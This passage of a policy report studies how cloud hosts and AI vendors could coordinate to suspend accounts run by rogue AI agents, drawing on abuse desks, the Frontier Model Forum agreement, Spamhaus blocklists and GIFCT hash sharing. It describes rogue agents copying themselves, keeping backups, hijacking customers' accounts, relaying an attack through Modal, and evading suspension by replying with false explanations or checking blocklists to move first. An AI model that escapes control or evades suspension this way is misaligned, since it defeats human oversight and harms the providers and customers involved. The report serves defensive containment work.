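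If providers suspend only the accounts that match both clues, 38 rogue accounts keep running, compared with 20 if they suspend every account that matches the first clue. A few remaining accounts may be enough to restart the rest. Providers could suspend the accounts that match both clues and have staff examine the 18 rogue accounts and about 990 innocent ones that match only the first.

The calculation depends heavily on the clues being independent, meaning that an innocent account that matches the first clue is no more likely than any other innocent account to match the second. In practice, it is often more likely to. Staff at one company may share a card, an office network and a login key, so an account that matches on one will probably match on the others. Customers who install the same popular agent software will have the same container hash and contact the same servers. If an agent has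 hijacked someone's account, that person's other accounts may match it on name, card and phone number because they have the same owner, even though the agent doesn't control them.

If half of the 1,000 innocent accounts that match the first clue also match the second, the providers would wrongly suspend 500 accounts instead of 10, and only about a quarter of their suspensions would be correct. In the worst case, all 1,000 would match both clues. With these detection rates, the providers would catch between 160 and 180 rogue accounts whether or not the clues are independent. So when providers wrongly assume that two clues are independent, nearly all of the harm falls on innocent customers.

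Two reports can also look independent when one is a copy of the other. Li and colleagues found that 93% of the addresses on one list of password-guessing attacks were also on another, but they couldn't tell whether the overlap came from copying. If host B flags an account because host A warned it, and host C treats the two reports as separate evidence, C has counted one observation twice. Providers should therefore note who first observed each clue they share, and how.

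The example's 0.01% false-match rate is also optimistic for many clues. If a network address wrongly matched 6% of accounts, the low end of what Thomas and colleagues found for new users, a search of 10 million accounts would flag about 600,000 innocent ones. Searching fewer accounts would reduce the number of false matches. If the providers knew that all 200 rogue accounts were among 100,000 that had recently started renting GPUs, the first clue alone would flag 180 of them and only about 10 innocent accounts. Providers could also test pairs of clues on ordinary accounts before an incident to see how often both match the same innocent customer.

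## Which sharing channels do cloud and AI companies already have?

Cloud hosts already take reports of abuse from anyone who sends them, and email companies exchange complaints automatically. The largest AI developers have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025. Some of these channels carry information that providers could use to suspend accounts together, but none of them coordinates the suspensions.

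### From a complaint to a suspension

Suppose an agent has rented a machine from a large cloud host and is guessing passwords on a hospital's website. The hospital can't tell who the customer is, but its logs record the network address the guesses come from. Public registries list the company that holds each address, usually with a mailbox for complaints, so the hospital can find the host's abuse desk, the team that handles reports of misuse.

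Amazon Web Services (AWS) accepts abuse reports from anyone, through a web form or by email. According to its *Abuse reporting FAQs*, AWS asks for the time and time zone of an attack, the addresses and ports at both ends, and log extracts. A reporter can attach a spreadsheet of many addresses, but AWS has no interface for other companies' software to file reports directly. Microsoft has such an interface, which accepts any number of addresses or links per report, while its web form accepts up to ten, according to *What's New in the MSRC Report Abuse Portal and API* (2024).

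The abuse desk then has to work out whose machine it was. According to AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs*, AWS does this partly by checking which customer had the address when the attack happened, so the exact time matters. AWS sends that customer a notice containing the report and sometimes the logs. The customer can fix the problem, dispute the report or ask for more time. If the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours, AWS may block the machine or suspend the account.

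AWS says that suspensions are rare and that customers resolve many reports themselves. When it does suspend, it tries to disable only the machine or other resource involved. The hospital gets an automatic confirmation of its report and an email when AWS closes the case, but AWS doesn't tell it who the customer was.

Google Cloud also expects the customer to fix the problem first. It groups a customer's machines, storage and other services into projects, and suspending a project shuts down everything running in it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats* that Google suspends projects only as a last resort, in cases that seriously endanger the platform or the customer's finances. Google prefers to slow down the malicious traffic and let the customer's legitimate work continue.

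Google has good reasons for caution. Many suspended customers are victims of stolen keys, and a suspension can take their whole business offline. A 2024 version of Google's help page promised a reply to appeals within two business days. By May 2026, customers were sometimes waiting up to three weeks, according to *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process*, a post by a Google community manager (ErikaB, 2026). If several hosts suspended an innocent customer together, the customer could face several such appeals at once and have nowhere to move its work in the meantime.

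The effect of a suspension also depends on what the host suspends. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a project with two owners keeps running if Google disables only one of them, so an agent could protect its project by adding a second owner. Suspending the billing account stops everything attached to it, which could include several of the agent's projects. Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months, so investigators should normally have time to copy the evidence.

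One Microsoft process comes closer to joint suspension because it involves both Microsoft and the resellers through which many customers buy its cloud services. Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide* tells resellers to suspend an offending resource and reply to Microsoft within 48 hours or by the next business day. If a customer poses an immediate risk, the reseller must investigate and, if it finds fraud, suspend all of that customer's other subscriptions. Microsoft can also disable the high-risk subscription without waiting for the reseller.

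Resellers have strong reasons to cooperate because they have a contract with Microsoft and are financially responsible for their customers' fraudulent purchases. Two competing hosts normally have no such contract, and neither loses money when an agent moves to the other.

### When the customer is a rogue agent

Abuse desks generally assume that the account holder will cooperate or at least fears losing the account. If a rogue agent opened the account, the abuse notice goes to the agent. The agent then learns that somebody has reported it, may see the evidence, and could have 24 hours to copy itself elsewhere. It could also write a convincing reply saying that it had found and removed some malware. Google Cloud can deliver abuse notices as log entries that software can read and act on, which would help a rogue agent as much as it helps honest customers.

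A joint suspension would need a separate procedure in which hosts don't warn the customer first, because one host that followed its normal procedure would warn the agent before the others were ready. Microsoft already allows for immediate suspension where necessary. Other hosts may do the same in emergencies, but they would have to agree in advance which cases qualify.

Notices work better for hijacked accounts because the real owner can cancel the stolen keys without losing the account. The owner won't get the notice, though, if the agent has changed the contact address. A notice would have suited the Modal customer whose open application OpenAI's agents used as a relay in July 2026.

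A more basic limitation is that abuse desks depend on victims to report harm. AWS lists the kinds of report it handles as objectionable content, abusive email, harmful network activity and copyright complaints. An agent that pays its bills and does freelance work on a rented GPU would prompt none of these reports. The "Responsible AI" category on Microsoft's *Abuse Report* page is for reporting web links, not machines.

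The host may not notice such an agent either. Mitchell reports that Google Cloud doesn't inspect the programs running inside customers' virtual machines. It infers cryptocurrency mining from signs visible from outside, such as unusual processor use and the rapid creation of new machines. An agent running a language model would produce similar signs, but so would thousands of ordinary AI companies.

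### Standard forms for a report

Reports are quicker to process if they arrive in a form that software can read. Shafranovich, Levine and Kucherawy (2010), in *An Extensible Format for Email Feedback Reports*, defined one for email abuse, known as the Abuse Reporting Format (ARF). A report has three parts:

1. a description for a human reader;
2. a short list of fields for software, of which only the type of report, the program that wrote it and the version of the format are compulsory;
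3. the offending email, or at least its headers.

ARF was designed for single emails, so it is a poor fit for an attack on a server. An open project called XARF (also written X-ARF) covers other kinds of abuse. When sent by email, an XARF report keeps the outer structure of ARF but replaces the third part with structured data. A sample report gives the reporter's contact details, the time of the abuse, the address and port at each end, and a copy of the evidence. The project has replaced version 3 with a completely revised version 4. *xarf-rs*, a software library for version 4, lists 32 types of report.

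A format like this could carry most of the indicators hosts would need to exchange, including file hashes and login keys, if its maintainers added suitable fields. Deciding whom to trust is harder, and Shafranovich and colleagues did not cover how to choose a recipient, check a report's contents or establish trust between the two sides. They also warned recipients not to assume that a report is accurate. This is a serious gap for joint suspension, because an attacker could send convincing false reports to get a competitor's accounts suspended at several hosts.

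There is also no agreed way to describe the agent itself. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. With input from 23 experts, they suggested recording the contents of an agent's memory, the tools it used, its level of autonomy and the other agents it communicated with. They focused mainly on agents that attackers have compromised, but suggested the same description could be used when the agent itself caused the incident.

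Only the developer or operator would have most of that information. A host would usually see an address, a payment and some traffic. Detailed reports also carry risks, such as the leaks of sensitive data and attacks on the reporting system that the experts mentioned. For a quick suspension, a short report with a few reliable indicators is probably more useful than a full account of what the agent did.

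### Automatic complaints between email companies

Email companies have partly solved the trust problem by agreeing in advance who may receive complaints. When a user of a large mail service marks a message as spam, the service checks whether the source of the message has joined its feedback loop. If so, it automatically sends the source a copy. The source can then take whatever action it considers appropriate, according to the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, which described the process in 2010 when the Abuse Reporting Format (ARF) became a standard.

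Complaint feedback loops had existed for more than a decade when *Complaint Feedback Loop Operational Recommendations* (Falk, 2011) described how companies used them. According to the IESG, which approved the document for publication, the loops were first offered only to mailbox, access and network providers, which used the complaints to find compromised machines and fraudulent accounts. The company Validity now runs the system behind many of the loops, so a sender can join several in one place.

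Falk's recommendations came from the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry body in which companies work together against online abuse. It has published more than 40 guides to good practice, according to M3AAWG's *Resources to Improve Your Operations and Collaborate on Security*. In 2015, M3AAWG and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade association, published a guide for hosting and cloud companies. According to M3AAWG (2015), it covers how to identify customers who are spammers or criminals, prevent abuse, deal with known threats, respond to different types of abuse and handle complaints.

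The guide's recommendations are voluntary, so a host can ignore them and still rent out machines. It also predates the rush to rent GPUs for AI. M3AAWG may be more valuable as a place for people who run abuse desks to meet, which could help avoid delays like the one OpenAI's Medicare warning faced.

Model vendors and cloud hosts could copy the feedback loop fairly easily. Each host would register its network addresses with the vendors. When a vendor suspended an account because a rogue agent was using it, the vendor's system would send the host any of the host's addresses from which the agent had called the model, with the exact times of the calls. The host could then find the customer in its own records, as abuse desks already do, without telling the vendor who the customer was.

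But a feedback loop sends each complaint only to the network that the traffic came from. In the earlier example with three hosts, a complaint about the agent running at A would reach only A. B, which held the backup, would receive no complaints, because its machine had only been checking whether the copy at A was still running. Alerting B would require a channel that sends A's indicators to every member.

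### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body set up by leading AI developers. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six companies that took part in the first stage: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

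Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past its safeguards).
- **Threats:** attempts to access or manipulate frontier models without permission, including information about possible attackers and technical indicators.
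- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits what members may do with the information. It permits nine uses, all for safety or security, including detecting threats, evaluating models, planning for incidents, improving safeguards and monitoring for misuse. These limits help protect members' trade secrets and reduce their risk of breaking competition law.

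In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could help with legitimate work or with a cyber or biological attack. The Forum said in May that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the members shared, how quickly, or whether anyone closed an account as a result.

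The agreement could cover some of the data needed for a joint suspension. A network address used in an attempt to steal a model's weights would fit the threats category. An address or payment token belonging to an agent renting GPUs might not qualify, because the category concerns threats to frontier models and such an agent may not be attacking one. Autonomy appears under capabilities of concern, but that category covers what models can do, not which accounts they use. The Forum's descriptions of the agreement don't mention payment data, sign-up details or other customer records.

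They don't mention any duty to suspend accounts either. A member that receives a shared address could do nothing, or it could presumably add the address to its detection system, find a matching account and suspend that account under its own terms of service. The Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is ongoing and mostly preventive, from incident response, which means containing a particular incident as it happens. Joint suspension is a form of incident response, which the Forum expects the affected developer's own teams to lead.

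Membership is another limitation. The agreement includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose clouds host a great many accounts. But the Forum says it brings together the teams building technical solutions to AI risks, who may have little contact with the abuse desks that suspend customers. Hugging Face and Modal were not among the six participants, although both had evidence about the July 2026 attack. The Forum plans to invite companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers. GPU rental firms, where an agent running its own model would most likely need an account, would presumably be invited later.

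### Newer proposals

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) could bring in many more companies. More than 120 technology organisations in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced it on 4 August 2026. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) lists SAFE's draft principles. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, promptly notify any organisation affected, and analyse together what went wrong. No single company would control the findings. At that stage SAFE was still a proposal, and its backers were inviting contributions.

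Near misses could be particularly useful. If OpenAI had noticed the relay its agents set up on Hugging Face in May 2026, the draft principles would have called for it to tell Hugging Face. But the backers want SAFE to focus on learning rather than enforcement, and it would mostly publish guidance, tests and rules for detecting attacks. These could help a host recognise the next rogue agent but would do little to remove one already running.

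The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The center would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, banking and information technology. Cloud hosts could presumably take part, but the plan doesn't give the center power over customer accounts.

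In late August 2026, AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Anthropic and OpenAI were among more than 100 signatories of an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. The letter called for technology vendors to share threat intelligence, but Riley (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale* that it contained no deadlines or measurable targets.

| Channel | Who belongs | What moves | How fast | Does action follow? |
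|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's abuse desk | Anyone can report to the host | Addresses, times, links and logs | AWS customers have 24 hours to reply, and AWS sets itself no deadline | Usually the customer fixes the problem, and the host may suspend if not |
| Microsoft and its resellers | Companies with a reseller contract | Notices about a customer's subscription | 48 hours or the next business day, or at once for serious risks | Yes, the reseller must act and Microsoft can step in |
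| Email feedback loop | Mail services and the senders that sign up | Copies of messages that users mark as spam | Automatically, once a user complains | The sender decides |
| M3AAWG | Member companies | Good practice and professional contacts | No set time | Each member decides |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI developers in the first stage | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Ongoing, with no published deadline | Each member decides |
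| SAFE, as proposed in August 2026 | Open to the wider AI industry | Incidents, near misses and lessons from them | Prompt notice to those affected, with no fixed deadline | Guidance rather than enforcement |
| US AI information-sharing centre, as proposed in July 2025 | Critical infrastructure sectors and government | Warnings about AI security threats | Not specified | No power to suspend accounts |

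## How does Spamhaus get many networks to refuse the same senders?

Blocklists work faster than abuse reports because subscribers decide in advance what to do about listed senders, instead of deciding after each report arrives. Spamhaus, a nonprofit, publishes lists of IP addresses that it considers abusive or unsuitable for sending email, and mail servers check them before accepting a message. Networks that have never contacted each other can therefore start refusing the same sender within minutes.

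The first such list was private. In 1997, the internet engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began recording the addresses behind spam they received and other bad behavior, according to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010). When other people wanted the list, Rand and Vixie distributed it as a feed for routers, which could then drop all traffic from those addresses. Many network managers only wanted to block email and weren't prepared to use the feed, so the two engineers also published the list through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to turn names into addresses. This version soon became more popular than the feed, and other people set up lists of their own.

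Spamhaus began in 1998. By 2010 it had 28 investigators and forensics specialists in eight countries, according to *CERT NIC.LV vs Spamhaus*, a Latvian report on a dispute with the organisation.

### One lookup, step by step

Suppose a machine with the address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message to a university that uses Zen, Spamhaus's combined list. Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* explains how such a check works:

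1. The university's mail server reverses the order of the four numbers in the address and adds the list's domain, which gives `99.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org`. The order changes because DNS names run from the specific to the general, while IP addresses run the other way.
2. The server looks up this name in the DNS, much as a browser looks up a website.
3. If the address isn't on the list, the answer is that no such name exists, and the server carries on with the message.
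4. If the address is on the list, the answer looks like an IP address but is really a code. For example, 127.0.0.2 means a known source of abuse and 127.0.0.4 means an infected machine.
5. The server refuses the message, or accepts it and marks it for further filtering. The university chooses which.

If the server refuses the message, the sender gets an error notice with the reason, so an honest sender can find out what went wrong. The lookup usually takes a few milliseconds, and the server doesn't have to run a refused message through spam and virus filters. A network therefore benefits from using the list even if no other network does, which helps explain why so many use it without agreeing to act together.

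A change to the list takes a little time to reach everyone because mail servers cache recent answers, storing them for a set period to avoid repeated lookups. If one address connects every second and the server keeps each answer for a minute, it looks up the address once a minute instead of 60 times. If the listing changes in that time, the server keeps using the old answer until it expires.

Spamhaus Technology's *DNSBL Access Comparison Table* says that new entries take 1 to 15 minutes to appear on the free lists, and that servers can reuse an answer for 60 seconds. A server might still accept mail from an address about 16 minutes after Spamhaus decided to list it. Spamhaus Technology, the commercial sister company, also runs a service that adds entries in real time and lets servers reuse an answer for only one second. Removals are delayed in a similar way, so a sender can stay blocked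 briefly after Spamhaus has cleared it.

### Four lists for different problems

Spamhaus keeps separate lists because an address can be unwelcome for different reasons.

| List | What it contains | How an entry gets there | How it comes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | Addresses that spammers or other abusers control or use | Investigators add it | The network's owner applies and Spamhaus decides |
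| Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | Machines infected with malware or controlled by a botnet | Automated tools recognise the machine's traffic | Apparently through an online form, once the machine is clean |
| Policy Blocklist (PBL) | Addresses that should not send email directly, such as home broadband | An internet provider or Spamhaus adds the range | Someone running a mail server at a fixed address can exclude it |
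| Don't Route Or Peer (DROP) | Whole networks run by criminals or by hosts that protect them | Investigators add it after gathering evidence | It leaves when Spamhaus removes the matching SBL entry |

The SBL has 30,000 to 40,000 entries on average, according to Spamhaus, while Spamhaus Technology's *About the data* puts the PBL at about 1.2 billion. An entry on the PBL doesn't imply abuse. Home computers normally send email through their provider's server, so malware probably sent any message that comes straight from one.

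The SBL is the list that most resembles a judgement about a customer. It covers spam, phishing sites, malware, password guessing and the machines that control botnets. When Spamhaus adds an address, it emails the company responsible for that address, and only that company can apply for removal. According to the SBL section of Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, a customer who has fixed the problem must persuade their provider's abuse desk to ask Spamhaus to remove the entry and to explain what was done. Spamhaus charges nothing for removal, but it alone decides whether to remove an entry. It also makes "informational" entries, which warn a network about poor behaviour without blocking anyone.

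Spamhaus is much more cautious about whom it includes in DROP because subscribers use the list to block all traffic, including visits to websites. DROP never includes addresses that belong to a legitimate network, even if that network has assigned them to confirmed spammers, according to the DROP section of Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*. Spamhaus' *Don't Route Or Peer Lists (DROP)* describes criminal networks that try to evade the list by rapidly changing their company names and network numbers, and hosts that move abusive customers to new addresses once the old ones are listed.

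### Where the power comes from

Spamhaus's influence comes from the people who run mail servers. It can't suspend an account or disconnect a machine itself. As Levine points out, anyone who uses a blocklist entrusts part of the management of their server to whoever runs the list.

Many networks may barely notice that they have chosen to refuse the senders Spamhaus lists. According to Jisc's *The Spamhaus Zen lists in Janet*, most mail server products check Spamhaus's lists or similar ones by default. Janet, the UK's academic network, also offers the Zen lists to the organisations it connects. Spamhaus says its data protects billions of mailboxes, so one investigator's decision to list a sender can have much the same effect as an agreement among thousands of networks to refuse it.

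Spamhaus can also make a host remove a customer by listing more of the host's addresses, which it calls escalation. It may list the host's own mail servers, a wider range of addresses or the entire network. It may do this if, for example, the host ignores listings for a long time or claims to have removed a spammer who keeps coming back.

For example, suppose a host has 1,000 customers, and one of them is a spammer who pays $500 a month. While only the spammer's address is on the list, the host loses nothing by keeping the account. If Spamhaus lists all the host's addresses, other networks refuse email from the other 999 customers too. If ten of them leave, each paying $100 a month, the host loses $1,000 a month, twice what the spammer pays. Escalation works by harming customers who did nothing wrong and probably didn't know they shared a host with a spammer.

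In 2011, Spamhaus asked the Dutch internet provider A2B to block traffic from Cyberbunker, a hosting company it accused of spamming. A2B objected that the accusation rested on a single message, and it would block only the address that message came from. Spamhaus then added all of A2B's addresses to its blocklist, and A2B gave in after about 24 hours, according to Virus Bulletin's *Dutch ISP sues Spamhaus for 'extortion'* (2011). A2B's owner told Silicon UK that he had filed two complaints with the Dutch police, accusing Spamhaus of "blackmail".

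### The Latvian dispute of 2010

A dispute in Latvia shows what can happen when Spamhaus escalates against the wrong network. Most of the detail comes from *CERT NIC.LV vs Spamhaus*, a report by the security team of Latvia's domain registry. The team was a party to the dispute, but its report reproduces many of the emails from both sides.

Spamhaus believed that a customer of Microlines, a small internet provider, was running machines that controlled a botnet. In April 2010 it listed Microlines' whole range of 8,192 addresses. Microlines asked it to list only the addresses those machines used. Spamhaus refused and said it would turn to LATNET Serviss (Latnet), the larger company that connected Microlines to the internet.

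On 4 June, Spamhaus listed 32 addresses belonging to an institute at the University of Latvia, thinking they belonged to LATNET Serviss. The institute's mail servers also handled email for the domain registry, state institutions and many other users. Spamhaus confused the two networks because LATNET Serviss had an abuse mailbox under the institute's domain name. CERT NIC.LV, which was part of the institute, handled complaints for LATNET Serviss. Spamhaus first replied that the listing seemed correct, then removed it after a second complaint.

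On 13 July, Spamhaus repeated the mistake with 256 of the institute's addresses. It removed them nearly 11 hours after CERT NIC.LV first complained. The next day it listed 256 addresses that did belong to LATNET Serviss and demanded that the company block all of Microlines. LATNET Serviss refused to cut off Microlines' innocent customers but agreed to block the two suspicious addresses. Spamhaus told CERT NIC.LV that this was not how its policies worked, and that it would list more of the company's network if the abuse continued.

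The two sides disagreed about whether Spamhaus had given fair warning. Spamhaus counted seven earlier notices to the abuse mailbox. CERT NIC.LV had records of three automated notices and a copy of an email to Microlines, none of which mentioned the two addresses. CERT NIC.LV had checked the addresses in the notices but never replied. Spamhaus's founder, Steve Linford, called the Latvian organisations "cluelessly negligent", according to Help Net Security's *Spamhaus disputes with Latvia’s top-level domain registry over blocked IP ranges*. Softpedia's *Trend Micro Defends Spamhaus Assessment in Latvian Blacklist Controversy* attributed the mistaken listing to outdated public records of who held which addresses.

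Spamhaus may well have been right about the botnet, because LATNET Serviss found a lot of traffic at the two addresses after Microlines had told CERT NIC.LV that no customer was using them. The second mistaken listing is harder to excuse, because CERT NIC.LV had explained the error less than six weeks earlier. Cloud hosts that share indicators could avoid repeating a false match by attaching corrections to their shared records, so that the next investigator sees them.

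### Who can overrule Spamhaus?

LATNET Serviss asked CERT NIC.LV where it could appeal. CERT NIC.LV admitted there was nowhere and called for an independent adjudicator for such disputes. Spamhaus essentially told LATNET Serviss that it answered to its users, who did not want email or any other traffic from places that hosted this kind of crime.

Austria's domain registry, nic.at, had raised a different objection three years earlier. Spamhaus wanted it to delete domains that criminals were using to imitate banks, but the registry refused to do so without proof that the owners' registration details were false. Wein explained to other registries in *„Phishing Domains“ and nic.at* that it did not want to become an "Internet Police". Spamhaus listed some of nic.at's addresses, and most of the registry's email stopped getting through. A reader complained in *Blocklists & Politics* (Carothers,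 2007) that nic.at had not sent any spam. People had adopted Spamhaus's list to keep out bad email, but Spamhaus was using it to change how a registry dealt with its customers.

Spamhaus accused the registry nic.at of knowingly serving criminals, in a listing whose text *Richtlinien gegen Phishing-Domains* (Weimer, 2007) reproduces. One of the phishing domains had been active for eight weeks, while other registries shut such domains down as soon as they heard about them. Lawyers for nic.at demanded removal, and Spamhaus eventually stopped blocking the addresses. The registry kept its policy on deleting domains but set up an abuse mailbox and began passing complaints to the companies that had registered the domains.

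Good-practice guidelines for people who run or use blocklists provide some safeguards (Lewis and Sergeant, *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, 2012). Operators should make their criteria easy to find and answer removal requests quickly, and users should avoid lists that charge for removal, according to Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012). Spamhaus publishes its criteria and removes entries for free. But its escalation rule applies whenever a network "appears to Spamhaus" to be a threat, so a host has little basis for arguing that a listing breaks the rules.

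Subscribers can stop using a list, but this is only a weak check on its operator. A subscriber sees less spam but may never learn that its server refused a legitimate message, because the error notice goes to the sender. Wrongly blocked senders have the best reason to complain, but only subscribers can drop the list. Senders can sue, as the email marketer e360 did in the United States, but that is slow and expensive.

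### What would carry over to compute

A blocklist works best against an abuser who has to keep making contact. A spammer contacts mail servers for every batch of messages, so the servers get repeated chances to refuse. Similarly, an agent that depends on a vendor's model has to call it at almost every step. Vendors could check the address behind each call against a shared list and refuse any that matched. This would be technically simple, since chat services already use DNS blocklists to check who is connecting, and Spamhaus suggests using some of its lists against spam comments on websites.

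An agent that runs its own model on a rented GPU has much less need to connect to other networks. Once it has opened an account and paid, the GPU keeps working even if the machine's address is on a blocklist. Other companies could refuse the machine's traffic, which might cut it off from customers or backups, but only the host could shut the machine down. A blocklist could still help the host reject the agent at sign-up if the agent came from an address with a bad record.

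A shared list of bad addresses may well not stop a rogue AI agent, because the agent can sign up from a newly rented server or through somebody else's machine. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face through Modal, so a list of known criminal networks would have been unlikely to stop them. Spamhaus's DROP list wouldn't include a Modal address even after the attack, since it leaves out legitimate networks. A broader list could include the address, but would then also block other customers who shared it or received it later.

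Using the existing email lists would also turn away many honest customers. Spamhaus warns websites not to block visitors whose addresses are on the PBL, since that would exclude many ordinary home users. It also advises against using the XBL to block visitors, because an infected machine's address has probably passed to somebody else.

A compute list could use indicators that are harder to replace than an address. Spamhaus Technology's *Available Zones* includes lists of malware files, cryptocurrency wallets and email addresses, which subscribers look up by hash. Hosts could look up payment identifiers or login keys in the same way. It also includes a list of web domains that first appeared within the past 24 hours, with a code for how many hours ago each appeared. With a similar list of new cards or wallets, hosts could at least see that a customer had no record and limit how many GPUs that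 customer rented at first. Many honest customers are also new, so this would justify a limit but not a refusal. In a talk for network operators, Stith (2024), who works for Spamhaus, pointed them to guidance on avoiding fraudulent sign-ups.

The reply codes would be useful for compute too. One code could mean that an agent had probably opened the account, another that it had hijacked a real customer's account, and a third that the evidence only justified watching. Hosts could then suspend the account, reset its credentials or investigate, depending on the code. They could also copy a safeguard against broken lists. Levine notes that some operators have shut down a blocklist by making it match every address on the internet, so a server that still used it would refuse all its mail. To catch this, every list should include one test address that always matches and leave out another that never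 should. Without such a test, a broken compute list could lead hosts to suspend all their customers at once.

Openness would be more of a problem. Anyone can check whether Spamhaus has listed an address, which helps honest senders. If a compute list were as open, an agent could check its own accounts every minute and move as soon as one was listed. The list would have to be open only to providers, and customers would need another way to learn about mistakes. Even then, a refusal by one provider would warn the agent, which could have several minutes to move if other providers were still using stored answers.

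Escalation would probably work against small GPU rental firms, which could lose many of their customers if large companies refused their traffic. The threat would be much weaker against the largest clouds, because few subscribers could do without traffic from Amazon or Google. *CERT NIC.LV vs Spamhaus* similarly claimed that Spamhaus would never have blocked Google's addresses as it had blocked the institute's. The harm to neighbours could also be worse than with email, because customers whose rented machines can no longer reach their data may have to stop work, whereas customers whose messages bounce can send them another way.

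## What have platforms learned from sharing hashes and account signals?

A mail server that finds a sender on a Spamhaus list usually refuses the message without anyone reading it. Social media, gaming and file-storage companies also share data about abuse, but each company decides for itself what to do about a match. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit, runs a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. Another program, Lantern, shares signals about child sexual exploitation. Because these include details of suspects' accounts, Lantern is probably the closest existing model for sharing indicators about rogue agents.

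### GIFCT's hash database

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017. Twitter, by then called X, left in 2025, but GIFCT had 44 member companies by November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). Members that sign an information-sharing agreement can search the database and add hashes to it, and GIFCT can also add hashes. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists 23 companies and services that had connected to the database or were connecting to it. Anthropic and GitHub joined GIFCT in 2025 but weren't on that list.

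Suppose a GIFCT member finds a propaganda video on its site. It computes a hash, labels it and adds it to the database, without sharing the video or anything about the user who posted it. If someone later uploads the same video to another member's site, that company's software hashes the upload, finds the match and flags it for a human reviewer, who applies the company's own rules. One company might delete the video while another leaves it up as part of a news report. GIFCT doesn't tell members how to use the hashes, and adding one never triggers an automatic removal elsewhere.

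The database holds two kinds of hash. An exact hash, such as SHA-256, matches only identical files. A perceptual hash depends on what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. *Perceptual hashing technology*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example in which each of a picture's 25 parts becomes a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. Shrinking the picture slightly might change one or two of the hash's 25 digits. Software can treat two hashes as a match if they differ by no more than, say, three digits. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

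GIFCT uses a similar method for the text of PDFs, according to its *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023). Cloud hosts could try this on an agent's start-up scripts. It would probably catch scripts with small edits, but an agent that codes well could write a completely different script that does the same job.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six hashes per item. It had grown by about 123,500 hashes in a year, but the number of distinct items was the same as GIFCT (2025) reported for the end of 2024. Members may therefore have been adding mostly new versions of known material, although they also remove entries, and those removals could have offset some new items.

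Companies label the hashes they share so that other companies can see why each one was added. A label can name a group on a United Nations sanctions list, describe the type of content, or link the content to a particular attack. About 92% of hashes have a label for the type of content. Of these labels, 76% are for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for credible threats of an imminent attack.

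Members can also record whether they agree with a label. Only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, though most of it was favourable. Members sometimes remove their own entries after feedback, or because they have deleted the original content and can no longer check it. Compute providers could likewise withdraw an indicator once nobody has the evidence behind it.

### The crisis protocol after Christchurch

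On 15 March 2019, a man live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. GIFCT's members responded by creating the Incident Response Framework, a procedure for warning one another when violence offline is likely to produce material online. Since September 2025 it has had three types of activation:

- **Perpetrator Content Incident:** the attacker or an accomplice made a recording or other content, and members can share hashes of it.
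- **Digital Footprint Incident:** the attacker had a significant online presence but published nothing of the attack itself.
- **Incident Advisory:** the facts are unclear or the event has no obvious end, so members mainly share information.

Activating a Perpetrator Content Incident requires a formal decision by GIFCT's board, which consists of Meta, Microsoft, YouTube and up to two elected members. GIFCT activated the procedure at 11:18 a.m. on 19 May 2026 after an attack in San Diego (GIFCT, 2026). It activated it again at 5:38 a.m. on 23 June after an attack in Montreal, according to *Perpetrator Content Incident Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Montreal* (2026). The log in GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* dates each incident to the day before. If those are the dates of the attacks, the formal decision came the next day both times. GIFCT was already exchanging information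 with members when it activated the procedure.

GIFCT used the framework 35 times from 2019 to the end of 2025, including 14 times in 2025. The log lists another 28 activations in 2026 up to 10 November: 10 for perpetrator content, seven for digital footprints and 11 advisories. The 2025 revision widened the range of events the framework covers, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean there were more attacks.

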